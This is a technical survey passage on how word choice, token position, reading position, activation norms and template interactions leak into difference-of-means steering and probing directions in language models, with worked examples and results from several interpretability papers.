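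The other theorem, by Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, allows for labels that are partly wrong or that describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. Suppose the model's own concept of happiness can be read from an activation $h$ as a score $\beta^\top h + \alpha$, but nobody knows the weights $\beta$. A researcher wants to raise this score by adding a unit vector, and wants the choice of vector to be safe whatever the weights are.

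The argument needs one assumption about the score, which is that it predicts the dataset's labels better than a constant guess does. "Better" means a lower average loss, and the loss has to be convex and monotonic: a higher score never increases the penalty on a happy sentence and never reduces it on a sad one. The usual losses for training classifiers qualify. With $\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, the proof has three steps:

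1. The average score of the happy group minus that of the sad group is $\beta^\top \delta$. Suppose that this is zero or negative. Replacing every score with its group's average cannot raise the loss, because the loss is convex. Moving both group averages to the overall average cannot raise it either, because the happy scores go up or stay the same and the sad scores go down or stay the same. Now all sentences have the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original score. That contradicts the assumption, and $\beta^\top \delta$ must be positive.
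2. Conversely, any weights with a positive $\beta^\top \delta$ can beat a constant guess after suitable rescaling and shifting. The assumption therefore tells us nothing else about the direction of the weights.
3. Adding a vector $a$ changes the score by $\beta^\top a$. If $a$ points along $\delta$, the score rises for all the weights that remain possible. If $a$ has any component at right angles to $\delta$, some possible weights point strongly against that component, and the score falls.

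So $\delta$ is the only direction that never moves the score the wrong way. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the weights may be almost at right angles to $\delta$, and then the score barely moves. The theorem is also about adding vectors, and Belrose leaves open why the same direction is often good for reading a concept from new kinds of text.

The theorem does help against random labelling errors. If someone flips 10% of the labels at random in two groups of equal size, $\delta$ becomes 20% shorter but keeps its direction.

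Subtracting the means does not cancel a confound that follows the labels. In the example with happiness and length, a score that depends only on happiness has $\beta^\top \delta = 0.6$, and one that depends only on length has 0.8, so both can beat a constant guess and the theorem covers both. Adding $\delta$ raises both scores, which makes it a safe way to raise happiness whichever score the model uses, but it cannot raise happiness without also raising length.

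Scores that rely on confounds beat a constant guess in practice. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes without any examples of the target concept. They classified the concept only marginally worse than ordinary probes did, and the average cosine between the two kinds was 0.62. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case with a difference vector meant to separate a model's successes from its failures at deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the failures are concentrated in one class, the subtraction gives roughly "follows" minus "contradicts", which is a preference for one answer and need not involve any reasoning about the sentences.

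### Agreement among pair differences

Researchers often check a direction by asking whether the individual pairs support it. Agreement among pair differences is their average cosine. Writing $d_i$ for the difference of pair $i$, the most direct version averages over all combinations of two different pairs:

$$A = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Braun also uses the average cosine between each $d_i$ and the mean vector, which is usually higher. If all the pair differences have the same length and $N$ is large, this average is about $\sqrt{A}$, so an agreement of 0.25 by the first definition becomes 0.5 by the second. The second definition can mislead when there are few pairs, because the mean includes the pair being compared with it. For example, two pair differences of equal length at right angles have a cosine of 0 with each other but 0.71 with their mean. Sonthalia and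 colleagues avoid this by leaving each pair out of the mean they compare it with.

Braun points out that agreement among the $d_i$ depends on how the examples are paired, although the mean vector does not. Shuffling the partners adds differences between frames to every $d_i$ and usually lowers the agreement. High agreement under the true pairing means that the pairs share a change, and Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when they do. But high agreement doesn't show that the shared change is the concept.

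A confound can even raise the agreement between pairs. In the example with happiness and length, noise of 0.01 per coordinate gives the noise in a single pair difference a magnitude of about 0.64. If the sentences differed only in happiness, the agreement would be about $0.36/(0.36 + 0.41) = 0.47$. When they also differ in length, the agreement rises to about $1/(1 + 0.41) = 0.71$, but the cosine between the average difference and the happiness direction falls from nearly 1 to about 0.6. An interaction that is the same throughout a template has a similar effect, because it also appears in every pair.

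Looking at the pairs one by one can reveal a confound if its size varies between pairs. Sood suggests measuring how much the length changes in each pair and checking whether pairs with a larger change also lie further along the estimated direction. But if a template makes every happy sentence one token longer than its partner, the check cannot detect the length confound because the change is the same in every pair.

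## How does the choice of words leak into the direction?

If every sentence from a template ends in "happy" or "sad", the resulting direction reflects those two words as well as mood. Lexical leakage is the part of a direction that reflects particular words rather than the concept.

### One word per pole

"Happy" and "sad" differ in more than mood. "Happy" is longer and more common, and it appears in phrases like "happy birthday" and "happy to help". "Sad" can also mean pathetic, as in "a sad excuse". Let $m$ be the change that happiness makes whichever word expresses it, with $-m$ for sadness, and let $e(w)$ be everything else that the word $w$ adds to the activation. If the frames match and the words don't interact with them, then

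$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = 2m + e(\text{happy}) - e(\text{sad})$$

The data can't separate these terms, just as data from one template can't separate the concept from an interaction that the template always adds. One could equally call the result the "happy"-minus-"sad" direction.

The emotion vectors of Zeng and colleagues have the same problem, because only the subjects vary across their pairs and not the mood words.

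### Ten words per pole

Suppose we use ten words a side instead:

- happy, glad, cheerful, merry, jolly, pleased, joyful, content, delighted, proud
- sad, unhappy, gloomy, miserable, sorrowful, dejected, despondent, melancholy, downcast, heartbroken

We can now split $e(w)$ into a part that is typical of its list, $s^+$ or $s^-$, and a remainder $r(w)$ that belongs to the word alone. With a bar for the average over a list,

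$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = 2m + (s^+ - s^-) + (\bar r^+ - \bar r^-)$$

The remainders point in different directions, so they largely average out. The spelling of "jolly" hardly matters when it is one word in ten. The typical parts don't average out, and these two lists differ in several unplanned ways. The sad words average 8.1 letters and the happy ones 6.1. "Despondent" and "downcast" are rare and literary, while most of the happy words are everyday English. Rare words are also more likely to be split into several tokens, and then the activation at the last token belongs to a fragment such as a word ending.

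An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose $2m$ and each word's remainder have length 1, and the remainders are at right angles to $m$ and to each other. With $k$ words on each side, the difference between the two sides' average remainders has length $\sqrt{2/k}$. The last column adds a difference in frequency of length 0.5, at right angles to the rest.

| Words per pole | Cosine with mood, lists otherwise matched | Cosine with mood, lists differ in frequency |
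|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Using ten words instead of one removes most of the error. Beyond that, how the words are chosen matters more than how many there are, since even an endless list with the same bias would leave the cosine at 0.89. Testing the direction on held-out words wouldn't expose the bias if those words came from the same source. Matching the lists on frequency, register (how formal or literary a word is) and concreteness corrects the bias, as far as the language has enough suitable words.

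### Word form and meaning in one activation

The size of $e(w)$ in a real model is hard to measure directly, but several experiments show that information about a word's form is a large part of its activation. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) separated form from meaning in Llama-2-7b using attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Earlier work had found that some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact tokens.

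What a head $h$ can copy from an activation depends on the product of two of its weight matrices, $O_h V_h$. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads:

$$L_C = \sum_{h \in C} O_h V_h$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix, which they call a concept lens, keeps mostly what those heads would copy. They built a token lens the same way from the heads that copy exact tokens.

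One test of the lenses used the old word analogies. Each word followed a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", and its activation was recorded at its last token. An analogy counted as correct if, for example, Beijing was the nearest of the task's words to Athens − Greece + China. The concept lens raised the accuracy to 80%, from 47% for the raw activations. For capital cities, it made the arithmetic as accurate as the model's own answers when the model was given five worked examples. The token lens did better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but verb forms like "searches" worked only with the token lens, perhaps because a verb's ending has more to do with agreement than with meaning.

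A pair difference in raw activations therefore contains enough information about form to spoil many analogies. Passing a happy-minus-sad vector through the concept lens might reduce this, although Feucht and colleagues tested only analogies between words. Because the lens combines 80 heads, its matrix doesn't fully discard any dimension, though accuracy held up when they kept only the strongest 256 of its 4,096 dimensions. If the meaning-copying heads also carry register or frequency, the lens would let those through.

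The effect of how the tokenizer splits a word seems easier to remove. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) took 500 words that are single tokens in five models and fed them in as two pieces, for example "air" and "port". They placed each split word before the same neutral sentence about Paris, averaged the activations over selected tokens of that sentence rather than at the pieces, and subtracted the usual background at those positions. They then compared the resulting vector with 500 reference directions, one for each intact word, which estimate how an activation makes the model more likely to produce that word later. The best match was the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. With the reference directions of the pieces instead, the match was right in at most 66.8% of cases.

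Gong and colleagues also ran a control with concepts that share their first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee", and report that their method still distinguishes them. In a related test, the model read a description that implied a phrase without stating it, and they ranked the phrase against the entire vocabulary and other candidate phrases. The full vector placed the phrase in the top ten in 85.1% to 98.3% of cases, compared with 39.5% to 63.5% for the direction of its first token alone. The scoring rule explains some of this gap, because it counts ties against a method, and phrases with the same first token always tie when only that token is used.

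These vectors depend little on how a word is split into tokens, but they still identify the exact word. A happiness direction should also depend little on which word is used, so "glad" and "cheerful" should give nearly the same vector as "happy".

### Evoking a word without naming it

A more radical way to limit leakage is to keep the word out of the sentences. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) does this with lists of clues, in order to steer a model from a source word such as "treasury" to a related target word such as "bank". One prompt asks the model to guess a word from "money, finance, teller, account", and its partner uses "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same domain, while the remaining clues point to "bank" in the first and "treasury" in the second. The steering vector is the average difference between the paired prompts'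 activations at the final token.

They chose 15 common nouns as targets, from "bank" and "clinic" to "guilt" and "luck". Candidate source words came from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and GPT-4o removed synonyms and words from other domains. For each combination of target and source, GPT-4o then wrote 500 pairs of clue lists, which went through four filters:

1. A script rejects a pair if a clue is the target or source word, a variant of either, or a near-synonym (a similarity above 0.7 in WordNet). It also rejects empty clues like "thing", and lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. About 18% of the pairs fail.
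2. GPT-4o checks six requirements, for instance that the shared clues fit both words and that the lists are balanced in style. It has to approve the pair three times out of three.
3. A probe must be able to distinguish the positive lists from the negative ones using the model's own activations, with an AUC of at least 0.70. The AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.
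4. Pairs whose positive lists are nearly identical are merged into one.

About 130 of the 500 pairs survive, or roughly 25%.

Wang and colleagues removed the filters one at a time to see which ones matter. Their main measure was GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 2, of how clearly steering had moved a sentence towards the target. The rating fell from 1.28 with all the filters to 1.18 without the script, 1.11 without GPT-4o's checks, 0.84 without the probe and 1.26 without the merging. The probe helps most, but it does not protect against leakage. It tests whether the model separates the two lists, but not why the model does so, and a pair with an unnoticed confound would therefore pass more easily than a clean one.

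### What the embedding baseline shows

Wang and colleagues compared their vectors with a simple lexical alternative. An input embedding is the vector that a model looks up for a token before the first layer, when no context has affected it. They subtracted the embedding of the source word from that of the target, gave the result the same length as the clue vector, and added it at the same layer with the same strength. For each target there were 50 sentence openings that suggested the target, 50 that suggested the source and 50 that suggested neither. They also measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable, as a sign of damage. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

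| Opening suggests | Score, clue vector | Score, embedding difference | Perplexity rise, clue vector | Perplexity rise, embedding difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| Source word | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.71 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.42 |

The figures of 1.28 and 0.43 are the least informative. Wang and colleagues kept an opening only if the unsteered model produced the intended word in at least three of five samples, so the model would usually have written "bank" in the first row even without steering. Openings that suggest the source are a harder test. On these, the clue vector's lead is proportionally just as large, but its score is only 0.66 out of 2.

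The comparison shows that the clue vector is more than the difference between two entries in the embedding table, but not that it is free of lexical leakage. Wang and colleagues added both vectors at layer 11, after the model had transformed its input many times. The embedding difference may fail because it is in the wrong form for that layer, even if word identity does have an effect. Wang and colleagues also chose the layer and strength for the clue vectors, although they report that tuning them separately for the embedding difference didn't help. A better baseline would use layer 11 activations from an ordinary substitution pair, whose sentences name "bank" and "treasury", but the lexical experiments don't include one.

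The target word can also leak in without appearing in the prompt. The prompt asks for a guess, and the model is about to name one at the final token, so the activation there probably already favours the token "bank". The vector could then encode little more than "the next word is 'bank'". One published example suggests that it also encodes the intended sense of the word. After "The government moved public reserves to the", the model continued with the bank of a river when given the embedding difference, but with a bank for safekeeping when given the clue vector.

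For some targets, Wang and colleagues compared vectors built from five different source words. The vectors towards "bank" from "treasury", "lender" and three other words had cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with each other. If each vector consists of one shared component and an unrelated remainder, and the remainders are similar in size, a cosine of 0.35 means that the shared component accounts for 35% of the squared length. Averaging five such vectors would raise its share to about 73%. When Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors, the score on openings that suggest the target rose from 1.28 to 1.46. The score on openings built around held-out source words was 0.59, so the averaged vector worked to some extent beyond its own word list. But averaging cannot remove anything specific to "bank", because that word is the target in all five vectors.

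That is not a problem when the goal is to produce the word "bank", but it would be if the goal were a direction for happiness or honesty. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues also used clue lists for behaviours. Their refusal vector scored 1.66 on harmful requests, compared with 1.36 for contrastive activation addition, which used multiple-choice questions as its pairs. On harmless requests, where a high score means needless refusals, their vector scored 0.28 and contrastive activation addition scored 0.58. But they had to switch off the check for near-synonyms because it removed useful clues such as "truthful" for "honest". They describe these results as preliminary.

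### Removing the telltale words

Free text dilutes the effect of any single word, but it doesn't equalize the two groups' vocabulary. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write about two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as admitting an error and hiding it. The two stories in a pair share their characters, setting and genre. For each concept, the researchers averaged the activations over the story tokens after the first 50 and took the difference of means.

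The two sides had matching plots, but word choice remained a nearly perfect confound. Word counts alone, without a language model, distinguished the sides with a median AUC of 0.986 over all the concepts, and removing 107 common function words like "the" and "to" only lowered it to 0.984. Among the English stories about errors, "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 where someone admitted the error and in none where someone hid it.

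Differences in vocabulary also predicted how quickly a direction became stable. When the two sides differed more in their word frequencies, the vectors from separate samples of stories were more similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.59 to 0.65 in the three model families. A direction may therefore become stable quickly partly because the two sides use such different words.

To find out how much the directions depended on these words, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten of the concept pairs and replaced every occurrence of each side's 30 most distinctive words with a neutral noun such as "place" or "item". As a control, they replaced 60 other words in the same way. Then they recomputed the directions in Qwen3-8B. At layer 21, eight of the ten directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The direction for universalism fell to 0.91 and the one for "utilitarian push" to 0.78.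 In the control, all the cosines were at least 0.98.

Most of these directions clearly do not depend on a few conspicuous words, but they may still depend on many inconspicuous ones, because 400 stories contain far more than 60 words that could distinguish the two sides. A template with one word per pole would fail the test completely, because replacing both "happy" and "sad" with "thing" makes the sentences in each pair identical and the difference of means zero.

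Lexical leakage also depends on the layer. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how far each token in the stories lay along the concept direction, and compared this with how typical the words were of one side or the other. The correlation with the current word fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output, while the correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 at layer 22. They also report that in the middle layers, the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, suppress the directions of the distinctive words more strongly than the concept directions. Deeper layers may therefore contain less lexical leakage from the token at the reading position, at least when the earlier text also expresses the concept, which it does not in "a chef is happy".

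Steering with the story vectors made the model use words typical of the target side more often. For 20 concept pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues counted the 20 most typical words in the model's answers. These words rose from 1.87% of all words without steering to 3.99% at the highest steering strength. Concepts with a larger increase tended to get better steering scores, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

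## How do length, position and the token that is read leak into the direction?

Positional leakage is the part of a direction that reflects length, token position or word order rather than the concept. For example, adding "not" to "a chef is happy" moves "happy" from the fourth place to the fifth and shifts every later token. If the template never changes, the position of "happy" and the length of the sentence both predict the label perfectly.

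In GPT-2, this leakage is easy to calculate at the input, where the model adds a learned vector $p(t)$ for position $t$ to each token's embedding. The embedding of "happy" is the same in both sentences, so before the first layer the negated activation minus the affirmative one is exactly $p(5) - p(4)$. This vector classifies every sentence from the template correctly, although no information about "not" has reached "happy" yet. Later layers add information about the negation to an activation that already contains the position.

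Frames of different lengths can reduce the problem. Suppose that "happy" occurs equally often at every position from $a$ to $b$ in the affirmative sentences, and always one place later in the negated partners. The average difference is then

$$\frac{1}{b-a+1}\sum_{t=a}^{b}\big(p(t+1)-p(t)\big)=\frac{p(b+1)-p(a)}{b-a+1}$$

because the positions in between cancel. For positions 4 to 11, that is one eighth of $p(12)-p(4)$. If the position vectors lie along a curve, this is shorter than a typical step between neighbours. If they lie on a straight line, nothing is gained, as in the earlier example in which one group was always longer.

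Many newer models, including Llama, build the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation instead of adding position vectors. The extra word still matters in these models, because "happy" is now two tokens away from "is" and can attend to one more token.

### Equal words, unequal tokens

Matching the number of words in a pair doesn't guarantee equal token counts, because rare words often take several tokens. How a word splits depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, a fixed list of character strings that were frequent in the text used to build it. Each model family has its own vocabulary, so a pair with equal token counts in one model may have unequal counts in another.

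*Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets* (2024) explains that designers of grammar benchmarks match word counts because sentence length affects a sentence's probability. Ueda, Mita and Komachi point out in *Minimal-pair Paradigmデータセットにおけるトークン長バイアスの分析と改善*, a Japanese paper on the same bias, that matching word counts may not be enough for models that read tokens. They found that unequal token counts caused a bias across languages and datasets, and that matching the token counts reduced it.

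Their concern is sentence probability, which usually falls with each extra token. A difference of means has no such penalty, so token count is a lasting problem only when it differs systematically between the two sides of the contrast. If the sad words are rarer and split into more tokens, everything after the mood word will come at a later position in the sad sentences. A grammar contrast would have the same problem if its ungrammatical sentences contained non-words such as "goed".

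In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) matched phrases from real film reviews by token count so that the sentiment words would be more likely to come at similar positions. This controls for position only partly, because two six-token phrases can have their sentiment words at opposite ends.

Reordered pairs such as "The dog chased the cat." and "The cat chased the dog." have the same number of tokens because they use the same words. The full stop is also in the same position in both, but "dog" is four tokens before it in one sentence and one token before it in the other. If the model keeps more information about recent words, a direction for "the dog is chasing" will also reflect that the dog came earlier. Passive sentences can separate role from order, because "The cat was chased by the dog." puts the dog last and keeps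 it as the chaser. Passives are longer, so each animal has to be the chaser in equally many of them to keep length out of the direction.

### Which token to read

In the pair "The chef is happy today." and "The chef is sad today.", the activations before the mood word are identical, so those tokens are useful only as a control. The table compares the other tokens that could be read, assuming that "happy" and "sad" are single tokens.

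| Reading position | The same in both sentences | What can differ besides mood |
|---|---|---|
| "happy" or "sad" | Position and all earlier words | Everything the model has learned about the two words |
| "today" | Token and position | Details of the previous word, and what is likely to come next |
| Full stop | Token and position | Whatever the model has gathered about the whole sentence |
| Average over all tokens | The frame's words | A mixture of the above, and the weight of each token if the lengths differ |

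In early layers, there are few useful places to read the activation other than the changed word, because the model has not yet moved the information elsewhere. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* therefore takes each concept's activation at the concept word itself, averaging if the word has several tokens. The method it adapts asks the model to talk about the word and takes the activation at the end of the prompt, on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That marker is the same for every word, but the model has to move the information there first.

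Reading the activation at the next shared token removes the direct effect of the changed word's embedding. It can't remove all information about the word's identity, because some attention heads copy exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues' token lens uses these heads. "Happy" and "sad" also make different continuations likely, and the activation at "today" may carry some of that difference.

Researchers can easily read the wrong token by accident. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) computed vectors from 204 contrasting prompts to separate test situations from real use. Reading at a fixed index often caught the end-of-sequence token or padding, which is filler that makes inputs equally long. The paper instead located the closing bracket after the chosen answer letter in each model's tokenization and read there. This bracket is the next shared token, because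 it is the same whichever letter comes before it.

No reading position is best for every task. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared different tokens for 512 concepts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the dataset and method held fixed. The choice of token greatly affected steering, and the trend was similar for the difference of means. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over tokens works better than using the last token for steering a model towards a particular language. It attributes this to language showing in every word, while the last token is sensitive to punctuation and position. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found last-token readings of colour descriptions unstable in some models.

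Another option is max pooling, which takes the highest value of each coordinate over all the tokens. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), max pooling gave the best results for social and governance topics in company-related text, while the last token was best for environmental ones. Max pooling can pick up a signal that appears in only a few tokens, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

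All of these comparisons measure performance, not leakage. If the test sentences share the training sentences' confounds, the reading position with the most leakage may score best. A direction also depends on the position where it is computed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that activations at intermediate tokens have their own class averages and spread, so a direction estimated there would differ from one estimated at the last token.

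### Sentiment at the comma

Tigges and colleagues showed how much information can collect on tokens that have no sentiment of their own. Their template was "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which a model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". The adjective and verb always have the same sentiment, as with "incredible" and "enjoyed". They used 85 adjectives, 55 of them for training, but only eight verbs.

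They computed the difference of means at the adjective and kept the verbs for testing. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the logistic regression weights and 0.83 with the direction between two clusters found without labels. Position and earlier context are fixed at the adjective, so these methods may agree simply because the two groups of words are easy to tell apart there.

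The verbs offer a stronger test, but not an independent one, because "hated" comes after "horrible" in the same sentence and attention can copy the adjective's sentiment to the verb. The verb's activation is unaffected by the adjective only at the input, before any attention. There the cluster direction classified 83.3% of the verbs correctly, and after the first layer it classified all of them correctly. The improvement could come from attention or from the model's further processing of the verb itself. The test also seems to have been very small, because every verb score is a multiple of one twelfth.

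Readings along the sentiment direction also give some idea of the layers at which negation affects a word. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples such as "Don't doubt it", in which a negation reverses the sentiment of a word. In 89% of them, the difference-of-means reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT2-small. A researcher who reads "happy" in "not happy" at an early layer may therefore measure mostly the sentiment of "happy" itself, with little effect from the negation.

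Tigges and colleagues used activation patching to find where the model stores the sentiment information it uses. This method replaces activations in one run with those from a run on a partner sentence. In GPT2-small, they found attention heads that copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie", and other heads that read it from there to predict the final word.

Commas play a similar role in the larger model Pythia-2.8b. In one set of short stories, one person loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation. The model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Tigges and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed and swapped the information that attention could copy from each phrase about parties. Swapping the phrases with their commas reduced the score difference between the two answers by 75%. Swapping only the words reduced it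 by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%.

Punctuation became more important when more text separated it from the rest of the story. One experiment compared patching certain phrases with patching the full stops after them. It also inserted irrelevant text before the rest of the story. Without the irrelevant text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens, it had 1.15 times the effect.

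Real film reviews gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained commas and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For this experiment they used a sentiment direction trained to change the model's answer, not the difference of means. Removing that direction from all tokens lowered accuracy to 62%, and removing it only at the commas lowered it to 82%. When they instead replaced each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation, accuracy fell to 81%. The model therefore seems to have used little from the commas besides sentiment when judging these reviews.

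Reading at punctuation is sensible because the token is identical across the groups and the model can use what is stored there. But the activation at a comma may summarize other things besides sentiment, and those would matter for a different concept. Both the adjective and the verb may also contribute to the activation at any token after the verb. Because the template always makes them agree in sentiment, we can't tell from the data how much each contributes.

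### When a few activations dominate the mean

Every activation has a direction and a norm, which is the length of the vector. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested which of the two carries a concept. For each combination of seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, they trained one probe on the raw activations, one on activations scaled to norm one, and one on the norm alone. In all 28 combinations, the accuracy with scaled activations was within 0.9 percentage points of the accuracy with raw ones. For film-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these accuracies were 92.4% and 92.5%, while the norm alone gave 53.4%. Across all 28, the accuracy of norm-only probes ranged from 45.2% to 57.9%, where chance is about 50%.

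Norms can still distort a direction. An activation is its norm $r_i$ times a unit vector $u_i$, so a group's average is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i u_i$$

An activation with a hundred times the usual norm counts a hundred times as much. Aparin and Gaintseva used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how much norms vary. At the last token of the prompt, it was 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma. When they pooled all the prompt tokens, it was between 100% and 479%.

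Much of this variation comes from the first token. In the Llama and Qwen models, this token acts as an attention sink, meaning that many attention heads attend to it by default, and its norm can be very large. In a text of 100 tokens, a first token with 94 times the norm of the others would by itself produce a coefficient of variation (CV) of 479%.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how many equally weighted items an unequally weighted average is worth:

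$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2}$$

With a CV of 8%, 100 activations have an effective sample size of about 99. With Gemma's CV of 53%, it is about 78, and with 479%, it is about four. At 479%, a few large activations dominate the average, and most of them probably come from the start of the prompt, where the concept may not have appeared yet.

When activations are averaged over tokens and one average is subtracted from the other, a huge activation on the first token cancels only if both sentences have the same number of tokens. Suppose that "a" has a norm of 1,000 in both "a chef is happy" and "a chef is not happy", and that the other tokens have norms of about 20 (the numbers are invented). "a" contributes 250 to the average over four tokens and 200 to the average over five. The difference of 50 is larger than the norm of any other token, and it comes from the sentences' lengths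 rather than from the meaning of "not".

Leaving out the start of the text avoids this. Scherbakov and colleagues skipped the first 50 tokens of each story. One could also scale every activation to norm one before averaging. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes suggest this would lose little information about the concept, though they didn't test it for averages over tokens. In the example, scaling would shrink the leak due to "a" from 50 to 0.05, compared with a norm of one for each token's scaled activation.

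### Balanced letters, biased steering

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a positional bias that balancing the data did not remove. They used contrastive activation addition with multiple-choice questions, in which the model picks option A or B, one of which shows the target behaviour. In many of their 40 datasets, the options were "Yes" and "No". They recorded the activations at the option letter, so the token they read was also the token that differed within each pair.

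They randomized whether "A" or "B" marked the target behaviour, and did the same with "Yes" and "No", so that the vector would not represent "A" minus "B". They then added the vector at seven strengths and measured the target answer's score minus the other answer's. They call the slope of this difference against strength "steerability". Without a bias, average steerability would be the same whether the target answer was A or B.

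The steering vector's effect often depended on which letter or word stood for the target answer. In a dataset on whether a model would accept a change to neutral goals, the vector steered better when the target was B. In one on self-awareness, it steered better towards A. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than towards "No", though not in every dataset. For several behaviours, steering moved the answers to almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. Letters and answer words explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it was unexplained.

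A simple model shows how this can happen with balanced data. Let $z$ be $+1$ if A is the target answer and $-1$ if B is. Suppose that one unit of steering changes the score of A minus the score of B by $zs + k$. The term $s$ is the intended effect, which favours whichever option shows the behaviour, and $k$ is a push towards A regardless of what A stands for. Steerability compares the target with the other answer, so it is

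$$z(zs + k) = s + zk$$

The shift toward the target is $s + k$ when the target is A and $s - k$ when it is B, where $k$ is the bias toward A. The average over a balanced test set is $s$, which hides the bias. If $k$ is larger than $s$, every question with B as the target, half of the dataset, moves the wrong way.

Balancing during extraction doesn't force $k$ to be zero. Let $e$ be the letter's contribution, added for A and subtracted for B, and let $v$ be the behaviour's contribution. The difference is $2v + 2e$ for pairs with A as the target and $2v - 2e$ for pairs with B as the target. Their average is $2v$, so the letter's contribution cancels. But $v$ need not be perpendicular to the activations that lead the model to answer "A". If it points partly that way, adding it favours A even if the estimate of $v$ is perfect.

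The reading position may add to the problem. Tan and colleagues computed the vector at the option letter, after the choice had been made, but added it at the last token of the prompt, before the choice, where it could have a different effect. They point out that adjusting the model's initial preference between A and B wouldn't help either, because this changes the starting score but not how strongly the score responds to steering.

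## Does a direction found with one template hold in another?

"The city of Paris is not in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Egypt" both contain "not", so subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever "not" contributes by itself. But "not" also changes which sentence is true, so the true sentence now names a country that doesn't go with Paris instead of the one that does. A word that appears in every sentence can therefore still change the direction by interacting with the concept.

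Suppose a model represents truth along a vector $t$ and the association between a city and a country along a vector $c$. In affirmative sentences, the true member of the pair also has the stronger association. In negated sentences, it has the weaker one. The two templates then give

$$d_{\text{aff}} = 2(t + c), \qquad d_{\text{neg}} = 2(t - c)$$

and if $t$ and $c$ are at right angles,

$$\cos(d_{\text{aff}}, d_{\text{neg}}) = \frac{|t|^2 - |c|^2}{|t|^2 + |c|^2}$$

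If $t$ and $c$ are equally long, the cosine is zero, so two templates that use the same cities and countries and differ only by the word "not" produce directions at right angles. If $c$ is twice as long as $t$, the cosine is −0.6, and the direction from affirmative sentences ranks false negated sentences above true ones. The affirmative sentences alone would not reveal this problem. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds gives $2t$, because the association $c$ cancels.

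### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets with this problem in mind, because other researchers had already noticed that a truth classifier could fail on statements containing "not". They worked with the LLaMA-2 models and wrote simple statements from fixed templates. The table lists four of the datasets, with the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability under the 70-billion-parameter model.

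| Dataset | Template | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]." | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The same with "not" | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]." | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish words | The same with "not" | −0.89 |

Two more datasets compare numbers, one using "larger" ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and the other "smaller". Others join two city statements with "and" or "or". The researchers also tested on three looser collections of factual claims from earlier work. They read the activation at the full stop. When they read it at the last word instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, so those ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

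In the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis separating true from false statements about cities and the axis separating true from false negated statements about cities pointed in opposite directions in early layers. They were roughly at right angles in middle layers and aligned in later ones. The toy case produces this pattern if association dominates at first and truth then grows stronger relative to it. The axes for "larger" and "smaller" statements were opposite in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark offer "close association" only as an example of a feature that might behave this way, and they did not identify the actual feature.

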